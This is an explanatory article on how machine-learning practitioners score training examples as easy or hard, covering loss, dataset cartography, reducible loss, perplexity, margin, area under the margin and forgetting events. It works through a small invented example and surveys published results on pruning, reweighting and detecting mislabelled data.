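# Easy and hard training examples in machine learning: how difficulty is measured and why no measure has an accepted theory

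## What it means to call a training example easy or hard

The learning difficulty of a training example is how hard it is for a given machine-learning model to get that example right. Practitioners estimate it by computing a difficulty score for each example in a dataset, then use the scores to rank the examples from easy to hard. Based on the ranking, they may give hard examples a different weight from easy ones, introduce them at a different time in training, or remove them from the dataset. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, nearly all of them rules of thumb. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) surveyed the methods used for language models and found no rigorous definition of difficulty that is generally accepted.

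### How supervised training works

Each example in supervised training pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "bird", from a fixed list of classes. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. It takes an input and returns a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training has access only to the recorded label, which may be wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses yᵢ for the class recorded for the input xᵢ and y_true(xᵢ) for the class to which the input really belongs.

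A loss puts a number on how bad a prediction is. For classification it is usually

ℓ = −log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so training steps the other way. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, each step takes a small batch B of examples, averages their gradients, and subtracts a small multiple η of that average from the parameters w:

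w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summed over the examples i in B.

The multiplier η is the learning rate. All the examples in a batch update the same parameters, so an example with a large gradient moves the model further than the others, whether the gradient is large because the example is instructive or because its label is wrong.

An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset, and training usually takes many epochs. A run is one complete training from a random starting point. Two runs on the same data end with different parameters and can produce models that make different predictions on the same example, so any score that comes from a single run may change in another.

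A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new data, such as random labels. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) gave random labels to 40% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and followed a network through training. The network first put the relabelled images in their original classes, and only later began to reproduce the random labels. A mislabelled example can therefore look very hard early in training and fairly easy by the end.

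### From a score to a split

Almost all the methods follow a procedure described by Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*. A method assigns a score sᵢ to every example, and a chosen threshold τ divides the dataset D into an easy part and a hard part. The scores get most of the attention, and many methods have no explicit rule for choosing τ. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) uses the median by default, which is sensible when a few extreme scores would distort an average, but puts half of any dataset in the hard part, however simple the dataset is.

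The split between easy and hard examples has three main uses. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss ℓᵢ by a weight wᵢ, so that training minimises the average of wᵢℓᵢ. A curriculum orders the data, typically with easy examples first and harder ones added later. Pruning discards part of the dataset before training, to save computation or remove bad data. None of these uses has a settled rule for whether to favour easy or hard examples. *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (Zhou and Wu, 2021) tabulates fifteen weighting schemes, of which ten give more weight to hard examples and five give more weight to easy ones.

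Evidence on discarding examples is just as divided. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a machine-translation system that has to use prescribed technical terms. The system's accuracy on those terms was 78.7% after training on only easy examples and 89.9% after training on only hard ones, with the same amount of data and the same quality checks for both. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), by contrast, reports that a language model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on Level 4 problems after training on Levels 1 to 3 than after training on all five levels. Training on a random subset the same size as the easy one gave worse results than either, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the gain.

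These results need not contradict each other, because "hard" meant something different in each case. The translation team had already screened out bad data, and its hard sentences were ones the system could learn from. For the small language model, the problems were near or beyond the limit of its capacity.

### Why an example may be hard

The most obvious cause of difficulty is a wrong label. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs that annotators labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) shows an SNLI pair in which the first sentence describes a blue excavator digging in cement and the second reads "a child was there". The pair is labeled as if the first sentence implied the second.

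Other inputs do not determine a label. In another SNLI pair that Gollapudi and colleagues print, the first sentence describes people standing in a city street with bright lights and glass buildings behind them, and the second describes them in front of brightly lit buildings. It is unclear from the first sentence whether the buildings themselves are lit, so two careful annotators could choose different labels. Correcting the label would not help because there may be no correct label.

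An example can also lie close to the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the model assigns to different classes. Such an example may have a definite answer, but a slight change in the model flips the prediction. In practice, these examples are hard to distinguish from ambiguous ones, and Gollapudi and colleagues group the two together.

Examples can also be hard because they are rare. An atypical example has a correct label but belongs to a rare kind, such as an object photographed from an unusual angle. Seedat and colleagues distinguish atypical examples from outliers, which come from outside the data distribution. In a dataset of handwritten digits, an oddly written seven is atypical and a picture of a dog is an outlier. Even typical examples can be hard if their whole class is small, because the model has few examples from which to learn what the class looks like.

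Forouzesh and Thiran reproduced several of these causes of difficulty to test whether ordinary scores could distinguish them. They assigned each of the 200 classes of photographs in TinyImagenet one of five levels of hardness. In one version of the dataset, each level had half as many images per class as the level below it, so the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many as the easiest. In another, they kept all classes the same size but filled the easy ones with rotated or flipped copies of a few photographs, which made the hard classes more varied. In a third, they altered the pixels just enough to move images closer to an accurate model's decision boundary without changing the predicted class. In all three versions, average loss rose and confidence fell as hardness increased, though less sharply in the third. Corrupting labels also raised loss and lowered confidence. A filter that removes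 high-loss examples to eliminate wrong labels will therefore also remove good examples of small or varied classes.

Hard examples are also difficult to tell apart from mislabelled ones in medical images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) scores each image by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. Entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled skin lesions and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but entropy alone could not separate the mislabelled lesions from correctly labelled ones that were hard to learn.

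The confusion matters because different causes of difficulty call for conflicting remedies. Zhou and Wu note that hard examples should get lower weights when labels are noisy but higher weights when classes are small. If a dataset has both problems, a weighting scheme based only on loss has no good setting. Seedat and colleagues would filter out outliers but keep atypical examples, and perhaps collect more of them. Forouzesh and Thiran warn that discarding correctly labelled hard examples can leave gaps in what a classifier learns about the true boundary.

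Gollapudi and colleagues trained a model on SNLI, discarded the training pairs with the highest loss and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on new pairs rose when they discarded the worst 10% and declined as they discarded more. Removing only the mislabelled pairs or only the ambiguous ones also raised accuracy, but without the ambiguous pairs the model became overconfident, giving its predictions higher probabilities than its accuracy justified. They argue that ambiguous examples normally penalise excessive confidence. The study used an unusual training method that estimates gradients from loss values alone, so the 10% figure may not carry over to ordinary gradient descent, though the trade-off between accuracy and reliable probabilities seems more likely to.

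Hard examples can differ in how they affect training even when none are mislabeled. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks a language model's answers to problems. Training on problems that the model had failed in all k attempts gave erratic results as k grew, with no consistent pattern across models and benchmarks. Some of those problems probably produced useful updates and others only noise, but they all had the same difficulty score.

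### What a definition would have to settle

Difficulty depends on the learner. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, called a problem hard for a language model if all sixteen of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they found 1,991 hard problems for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for OLMo-2-7B. On SciKnowEval, a set of science questions, the order reversed, with 1,003 hard problems for Qwen3-8B and 493 for OLMo-2-7B, so no single ranking of the two models explains both results. The team did not keep the number of problems it screened for OLMo-2-7B, so these counts are more reliable than any percentages would be.

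An example's difficulty also depends on the network's architecture, through its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Baldock and colleagues found that image difficulty was more similar between two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, than between a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one.

Difficulty can also be defined without reference to the learner. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides existing measures into those that depend only on the data, such as an example's similarity to its neighbours, and those that depend on the model's behaviour in training. Wu uses "complexity" for fixed properties, such as length or the number of reasoning steps, and "difficulty" for what varies with the model. Complexity is easier to define, but it cannot explain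 the reversal between MATH and SciKnowEval. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept that difficulty depends on the model and ask anyone who publishes an estimate of it to report the model, the sampling settings, the answer checker and the date.

The date belongs on that list because difficulty changes as a model trains. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, point out that a score based on the loss in one epoch varies between epochs for the same example. *LiLAW* (2025) compared scores at different epochs on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with noise in half the labels. Each score was judged by the probability that it ranks a random mislabelled example above a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. EL2N, which is based on the size of a model's prediction errors, fell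 from 0.918 at epoch 3 to 0.757 at epoch 10. GraNd, which is based on the size of the gradient, rose from 0.640 to 0.703. A third score hardly changed. It averages, over epochs, the gap between the model's output for the recorded label and its highest output for any other label.

An example's difficulty also depends on the rest of the training set. In the first two datasets that Forouzesh and Thiran built, the photographs in the hard classes were unaltered. They were hard because the training set had too few images of the same class, or too many different ones. So nobody can compute a photograph's difficulty from the photograph alone. A definition of difficulty has to specify a training set or average over many possible ones, as Zhu and colleagues do.

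Finally, an example's difficulty can depend on whether it is in the training set. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each time holding out a different random tenth of the images, and recorded how many layers it took for the prediction on each image to settle. For many images, this number depended on whether the image was held out. Predictions for birds in flight against a blue sky settled early when the images were held out, usually on the wrong class, because the birds look like aeroplanes. When the same images were in the training set, labelled "bird", their predictions settled late. Predictions for ostriches settled late when the images were held out and early when the network had trained on them. Whether an ostrich is an easy example therefore depends on whether "difficulty" means the difficulty of fitting a known label or of predicting an unknown one.

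*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which is about training language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, takes its difficulty scores only from held-out examples. Otherwise an example could look easy just because it happened to come up early in training.

### Four invented examples

The figures below are invented. They show the probability that the model gives to each example's recorded label after each epoch of a single five-epoch run on a two-class problem. All four examples are in the training set.

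| Example | Kind | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | typical | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Q | borderline | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| R | atypical | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| S | mislabelled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

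## Loss, predicted probability and margin

Anyone who trains a classifier can get a difficulty score directly from its output. The loss can serve as one as early as epoch 1, when the four invented examples have losses of 0.22 for P (typical), 0.60 for Q (borderline), 1.61 for R (atypical) and 2.30 for S (mislabelled). By epoch 5, the losses are 0.01 for P, 0.36 for Q, 0.05 for R and 0.51 for S. P is still the easiest and S the hardest, but Q is now harder than R, so the ranking of these two depends on when the loss is measured.

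Loss is popular nonetheless. Zhou and Wu counted published weighting schemes by criterion and found ten that use loss, two that use class size, one that uses the gradient and one that uses margin. The ten include schemes that use the predicted probability p, such as focal loss, because ℓ = −log p converts one into the other. At any single moment in training, −log p, 1 − p and every other score that falls as p rises put the examples in the same order. Once these scores are averaged, they can order the examples differently.

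### Averages over training

Many methods average the loss or the probability over several epochs to get a steadier score. The table gives both averages for the invented run, along with the standard deviation of the probability and the share of epochs in which the prediction was correct.

| Example | Mean loss | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Epochs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
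| P (typical) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Q (borderline) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 3 of 5 |
| R (atypical) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 3 of 5 |
| S (mislabelled) | 1.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 of 5 |

R is harder than Q by mean loss but easier by mean confidence. Mean loss is the mean of −log p, which equals minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities, and a geometric mean drops sharply when one term is small. R's geometric mean is 0.51 and Q's is 0.55. Nearly half of R's total loss comes from epoch 1, when its label had a probability of 0.20. Compared with mean confidence, mean loss therefore gives more weight to a short spell of being badly wrong and less to a long spell of being unsure, and neither formula shows which of these should count as difficulty.

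The length of training also affects whether the two scores agree. If a sixth epoch gave R a probability of 0.97 and Q a probability of 0.60, their mean losses would be 0.57 and 0.58, and the scores would again rank them in the same order.

Scores averaged over epochs still differ between runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 forty times. Mean loss and mean accuracy generally varied more from run to run for hard examples than for easy ones, but the easy examples' scores were so close together that small changes could still reorder them.

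### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, proposed plotting each example by two numbers from a single run. Confidence is the mean probability of the label over E epochs, and variability is its standard deviation:

μᵢ = (1/E) Σ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

σᵢ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ]

They drew these maps for four language datasets, using the pretrained model RoBERTa-large, and named three regions. "Easy-to-learn" examples, which make up most of the data, have high confidence and low variability. "Hard-to-learn" examples have low confidence and low variability. "Ambiguous" examples have high variability.

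The last name refers to the model's behaviour, not to the input, and is easy to misread. In the invented run, R has the highest variability, although its label is clear and its probability rose at every epoch. Q, whose probability stayed around one half, has a third as much. A standard deviation ignores the order of the epochs, so it cannot distinguish steady progress from wavering. Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared confidence and variability with how often human annotators agreed on a label. Agreement rose with confidence, and variability helped little in predicting agreement once confidence was known.

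The maps were useful for choosing training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. They tested each model on further WinoGrande sentences and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a separately built set of similar problems. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
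|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| The hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| The third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The model trained on one third of the data thus scored 1.6 percentage points higher on the outside test than the model trained on all of it, and nearly as high on the original test. Selecting that third saves no computation the first time, because drawing the map requires training on the full dataset.

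Easy examples still helped training, however. When the team kept only the most variable 17% of WinoGrande, or less, the model never rose above chance, even after restarts. Training on random subsets of similar sizes still worked until the subsets became too small. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples made training succeed, and the model was then more accurate on WinoGrande than one trained on a random subset. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again.

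The team also used confidence to look for wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to identify the flipped examples from confidence alone. It made no mistakes on a test set built in the same way, but this test was easy because all the flipped examples came from the easy-to-learn region, where wrong labels stand out most. A classifier that used only variability did much worse.

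Real labelling errors were harder to identify. The confidence classifier flagged 31 examples in the original WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. The 67% figure is based on at most 31 examples, and none of the percentages separate wrong labels from unclear inputs. In early trials, removing the flagged WinoGrande examples made little difference to accuracy.

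### Loss compared with a reference model

A high loss can mean that the model has not yet learned an example or that no model could predict its label. Checking how another model does on the same example can help separate the two cases. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, derived a score that makes this comparison from the goal of training, at each step, on the example that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set.

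Taken literally, the goal would require a trial update for every candidate. Bayes' rule offers a way round. Learning the candidate's label multiplies the probability of the held-out labels by some factor, and learning the held-out labels multiplies the probability of the candidate's label by the same factor. Write L[y | x; D] for the loss on the candidate (x, y) of a model trained on data D, D_t for the data used so far and D_ho for the held-out set. The best candidate is then the one with the largest

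L[y | x; D_t] − L[y | x; D_t, D_ho].

The second term still needs constant retraining, so they replaced it with the loss of a fixed model trained on the held-out set alone:

reducible loss = L[y | x; D_t] − L[y | x; D_ho].

In practice, the reference model computes its loss on every training example once, before training starts. At each step, the trainer draws a large random batch, computes the current model's losses, subtracts the reference model's stored losses, and trains on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

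If a reference model gives the labels of R and S probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05, then after epoch 1 R's reducible loss is 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92 and S's is 2.30 − 3.00 = −0.70. The trainer therefore puts R, the atypical example, first and S, the mislabelled one, last. Plain loss would reverse that order. But this ranking depends on the reference model having been trained on examples similar to R. If it gave R's label a probability of only 0.15, R's reducible loss would be −0.29 and the trainer would skip R too. Mindermann and colleagues think it is right to skip outliers because they matter little to average test loss, but they warn that the method might neglect minority groups for the same reason.

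The derivation supports the idea behind the score better than it supports the exact ranking of examples. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the low-compute score, with all its shortcuts, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with a much more faithful version that retrained five networks at every step.

Reducible loss still had a clear advantage in the experiments with noisy labels. With random labels on 10% of CIFAR-100, a network that always trained on the highest-loss examples ended at 4% accuracy, compared with 50% for ordinary shuffling and 60% for reducible loss. The highest-loss examples included many with corrupted labels. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs with labels scraped from the web, reducible loss reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, compared with 30 for shuffling, although the reference model itself was only 62% accurate. Selecting the examples with the lowest reference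 loss, without considering the network's own loss, reached only 48%, presumably because it kept returning to examples that the network already knew.

These speedups are measured in epochs, not hours, and assume spare machines to do the scoring. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) counted scoring time as part of training time. They trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch for fixed times of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one graphics card. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with reducible loss and 2.10 with ordinary training. They then repeated the 12-hour comparison without counting scoring time. Validation loss was slightly better than with ordinary training, 2.19 against 2.21, but the average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, was slightly worse. Each run covered less than one pass through the text, so there was little repetition to skip,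 which may be why the method did not produce the large gains seen on photographs.

Later methods apply the same subtraction to language models, often to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). *Rho-1* (2024) uses it to select tokens during pretraining. According to *ssToken* (2025), the reference model in *Rho-1* is a copy of the base model trained further on high-quality text, and *Rho-1* keeps a fixed share of the tokens, those on which the current model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also takes the difference between two models' losses on each token, then combines the differences into one score for the example.

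*BLADE* (2026) argues that a frozen reference model's scores distinguish less well between examples as the trained model improves, and proposes periodically synchronising the reference with that model. This brings back some of the retraining that Mindermann and colleagues had dropped to save time.

### Perplexity

A language model learns from raw text by predicting each token from those before it, so the next token plays the part of the label. Perplexity turns the average loss over a text of n tokens into a single number:

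perplexity = exp[ (1/n) Σ −log p(tokenⱼ | earlier tokens) ].

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss averaged over the tokens of a text, rather than over training epochs. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually compute perplexity with a model other than the one being trained, so it measures how difficult the text is for that other model.

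Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested perplexity as a way to prune web text before pretraining. They ranked the text by perplexity, kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, and trained new models of 124 million parameters on each part. The middle worked best. Compared with training on all the text, training on the middle half improved perplexity on new web text by 0.97%, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Text with the lowest perplexity made poor training data. Pruning by two scores that take more compute, EL2N and a measure of how much text a model can recite from memory, never beat training on all the text.

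The improvement is about 1% on text from the same source, and other researchers have chosen differently. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) presents a method for picking examples for people to label. It keeps the texts with the lowest perplexity and sends the rest for a further quality check, since surprising text may be noise. The perplexities come from a simple statistical model rather than a neural network, and it predicts each token from counts of short sequences.

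*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small model can choose data for a large one. The 2025 conference version reports that pruning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on later tasks by up to 2.04 points, and that the model matched the unpruned baseline in up to 1.45 times fewer steps. The best way to prune varied with the dataset's make-up, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. So there is decent evidence that perplexity helps to sort text, but none for a fixed rule about whether to keep text with high or low perplexity.

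### Margin

All the scores so far depend on the probability of the recorded label alone. Margin also takes the competing labels into account. The idea is older than deep learning and has a geometric origin. Suppose there are two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear classifier that computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts its sign. The margin of an example is

y f(x) / ‖w‖,

its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if it lies on the wrong side. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, the support vector machine chooses the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Only the examples nearest to that boundary determine its position. One could delete all the others and get the same classifier.

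When classes overlap, as they often do in real data, the support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), plus a penalty on the size of w. The hinge loss is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary (y f(x) ≥ 1) and grows linearly as y f(x) falls below 1. Zhu and colleagues observe that, with hinge loss, a margin-based score is a loss-based score.

The distance from an example to a neural network's boundary is hard to compute, so the usual substitute is a gap between outputs. A network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the largest other logit:

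m = z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j.

Some researchers compute the margin from probabilities instead of logits. With two classes, both margins and the loss rank examples by difficulty in the same order at a given moment. The probability margin is 2p − 1 and the logit margin is log(p / (1 − p)), so both rise whenever p rises, while loss falls.

With three classes the agreement can fail. Take two predictions, with the recorded label's probability first:

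| Prediction | Loss | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The second example is easier by loss, because its label has the higher probability. The first is easier by margin, and the model classifies it correctly, because the remaining probability is split between two other classes. In the second example, one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, so the model predicts that class instead. Logit margins order the two examples the same way as probability margins. With k classes, a label with a probability between 1/k and 1/2 may or may not be the model's prediction. This range is narrow with three classes and much wider with a hundred, which leaves more room for loss and margin to rank examples differently.

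### Area Under the Margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, averaged the logit margin over T epochs:

AUM = (1/T) Σ m⁽ᵗ⁾.

This score barely changed between epochs in the comparison in *LiLAW*. It relies on how a network learns a wrong label. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", its own gradient pushes the network towards "dog", while the gradients of correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". Until the network memorises the photograph, it tends to predict "bird", so the margin stays negative. An unusual dog also starts with a low margin, but the gradients of other dogs help raise it. The margin at a single epoch is too erratic to separate the two cases. In plots by Pleiss and colleagues, the margin curves of a clean and a mislabelled image cross several times, but their running averages separate after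 a few epochs.

For the invented examples, the AUM is 2.92 for P, 0.23 for Q, 0.62 for R and −1.31 for S. Like mean confidence, it ranks R as easier than Q, even though margin and loss rank the examples the same way at every epoch. Kwok and colleagues used probabilities in place of logits, which gives 0.84, 0.11, 0.18 and −0.50. With two classes, that version equals twice the mean confidence minus one, so it adds no information to mean confidence.

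A ranking still needs a threshold, and zero is a poor one. On CIFAR-100 with random labels on 40% of the images, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues found the threshold by planting errors on purpose:

1. Add a fake class to the c real ones, and move N/(c + 1) of the N training examples into it at random.
2. Train until the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, before the network has memorised much, and record every example's AUM.
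3. Take the 99th percentile of the AUM among the planted examples as the threshold.
4. Flag every other example at or below it.
5. Repeat with a different planted set, to check the examples that served as plants the first time.

Every planted example is certainly mislabelled, because its class does not exist. The two partial runs cost about as much as one full one.

When Pleiss and colleagues randomised many of the labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, consistently at least 90% of the images the method flagged were mislabelled (precision), and it caught at least 90% of the mislabelled images (recall). Detection was worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when few labels were wrong. Removing the flagged images from CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained on only the correctly labelled images.

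The gains were smaller on datasets without added noise. On WebVision50, about 100,000 images with labels from search queries, the method removed 17.8% of the data and error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. On the original CIFAR-100 it removed 13% and error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet it removed under 3% and error was essentially unchanged, going from 24.2% to 24.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was highest when the number of images removed matched the number selected by the planted threshold, and removing images at random lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the threshold is well placed, but it does not prove that all the removed images were mislabelled, since some may have been ambiguous.

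The method can fail badly when the labelling errors are systematic. Suppose 40% of all birds are labelled "dog" and all other labels are correct. The network learns to give any bird a probability of about 0.4 for "dog", so mislabelled birds have only slightly negative margins. The planted examples have much lower margins, because nothing distinguishes the members of the fake class from other images, so the threshold is too low to catch the mislabelled birds. With this kind of noise in CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images left an error of 41.3%, compared with 43.7% without cleaning and 16.0% for the best competing method. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such extreme cases are common in practice.

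### Margin theory and single examples

Margin has something that the other scores in this section lack, a body of theorems about generalisation. A standard one concerns linear classifiers with b = 0 and ‖w‖ at most 1, on inputs of length at most B. Fix a margin γ > 0 and draw n training examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 2B/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

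If a classifier puts most training examples on the correct side of its boundary by a wide margin, it must do well on new data. Related bounds exist for neural networks, with more complicated measures of the network's size. Pleiss and colleagues cite these bounds as a motivation for their score.

The theorem bounds a classifier's error over the whole distribution. Individual examples enter the bound only through a count, so it would not change if two examples exchanged margins. The theorem therefore does not establish margin as the principled measure of difficulty, and it does not imply that an example with a small margin is mislabelled, rare or worth training on.

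Zhu and colleagues describe margin-based difficulty as the distance to the underlying decision surface that truly separates the classes. Nobody can measure that distance, so every practical score uses the distance to the boundary the model has learned. The two distances differ for exactly the examples that a difficulty score is meant to find. For instance, the mislabelled example S has a probability margin of +0.20 after epoch 5. It lies on the side of the learned boundary that matches its label, but only because the network has bent that boundary to fit the wrong label, and it is on the wrong side of the true boundary. AUM reduces this problem by averaging the margin over the period before most of the bending happens. This approach is sensible and the detection results support it, but it is not based on the theorem.

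## Forgetting events and the time at which an example is learned

AUM works because networks usually fit wrong labels late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, provided much of the early evidence for this by training networks on both real and random data. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the exceptions later. If so, the order in which a network learns its training examples ranks them by difficulty, and a record of its right and wrong predictions during training is enough to compute that order.

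### Simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for a single epoch 100 times, with a new random start each time, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When the team replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With real images and random labels, the differences were small but larger than chance would produce, which suggests that the network still used some features the images had in common.

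In another experiment, they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They measured the complexity of the learned function by counting the images whose predicted class flipped after an unnoticeable change to the pixels. A high count means that many images lie close to a decision boundary. The count rose steeply as the network began to fit the random labels.

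That measure describes a whole network, not a single example. Without a separate definition of a simple pattern, the explanation risks being circular: an example is easy because it fits a simple pattern, and a pattern is simple because networks learn it early. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) says that Arpit and colleagues gave no rigorous explanation of the effect. The theory is more developed for deep linear networks trained on squared error, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first.

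### Counting forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked at what happens after a network first gets an example right. A forgetting event is a change from classifying an example correctly to classifying it wrongly. Their algorithm counts these events during ordinary training:

1. Set a counter Tᵢ to 0 for every example, and set its last result to "wrong".
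2. Draw a batch, and check whether the current model classifies each example in it correctly.
3. If an example's last result was "right" and the new one is "wrong", add 1 to its Tᵢ.
4. Store the new results, update the model on the batch, and return to step 2 until training ends.

The algorithm checks an example only when it comes up in a batch, so it misses changes in between and gives a lower bound on the true number of forgetting events. When ranking examples, Toneva and colleagues treat one that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often. They call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

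The table applies the count, and two related scores based on time, to the four invented examples. A probability above 0.5 counts as correct.

| Example | Correct at epochs | Forgetting events | First epoch learned | Epoch learned for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical) | 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q (borderline) | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| R (atypical) | 3 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| S (mislabelled) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

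The mislabelled example, S, ties with the typical one as the easiest when difficulty is measured by forgetting events. The rule for examples that the network never learns does not apply here, because the network learns S in the last epoch. If training had stopped after epoch 4, that rule would have made S the hardest of the four examples.

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on four image datasets. Permuted MNIST is MNIST with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. For the first three datasets, an example counts as unforgettable only if the network did not forget it in any of five runs.

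| Dataset | Unforgettable examples | Share removed without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | up to 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | up to 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | up to 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6% | about 8% |

In the removal tests, Toneva and colleagues discarded the least forgotten examples first and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, discarding 35% of the images this way lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%, while discarding images at random lowered it quickly. They also removed blocks of 5,000 images that the network had forgotten a similar number of times. Accuracy generally fell more when the removed images had been forgotten more often, but this trend reversed for some of the most forgotten images, which the researchers suspect include outliers and mislabeled examples.

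Another experiment suggests why the unforgettable images are dispensable. The team trained a network on 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching between the two sets every 20 epochs. Accuracy on the unforgettable images barely fell while the network trained on the forgettable ones, but accuracy on the forgettable images fell sharply after each switch to the unforgettable ones. The forgettable images apparently contain most of what the network needs to classify the unforgettable ones, but not vice versa.

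The counts were fairly stable. On CIFAR-10, counts from two runs had an average correlation of 0.89, and totals over two groups of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. To see how much forgetting chance would produce, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the gradients from a normal run and applied them to a copy of the network. The copy forgot each example about twice at most. Counts from one network were also useful for choosing training data for a larger one, which stayed close to its best accuracy when trained without the 30% of images that the smaller network had forgotten least.

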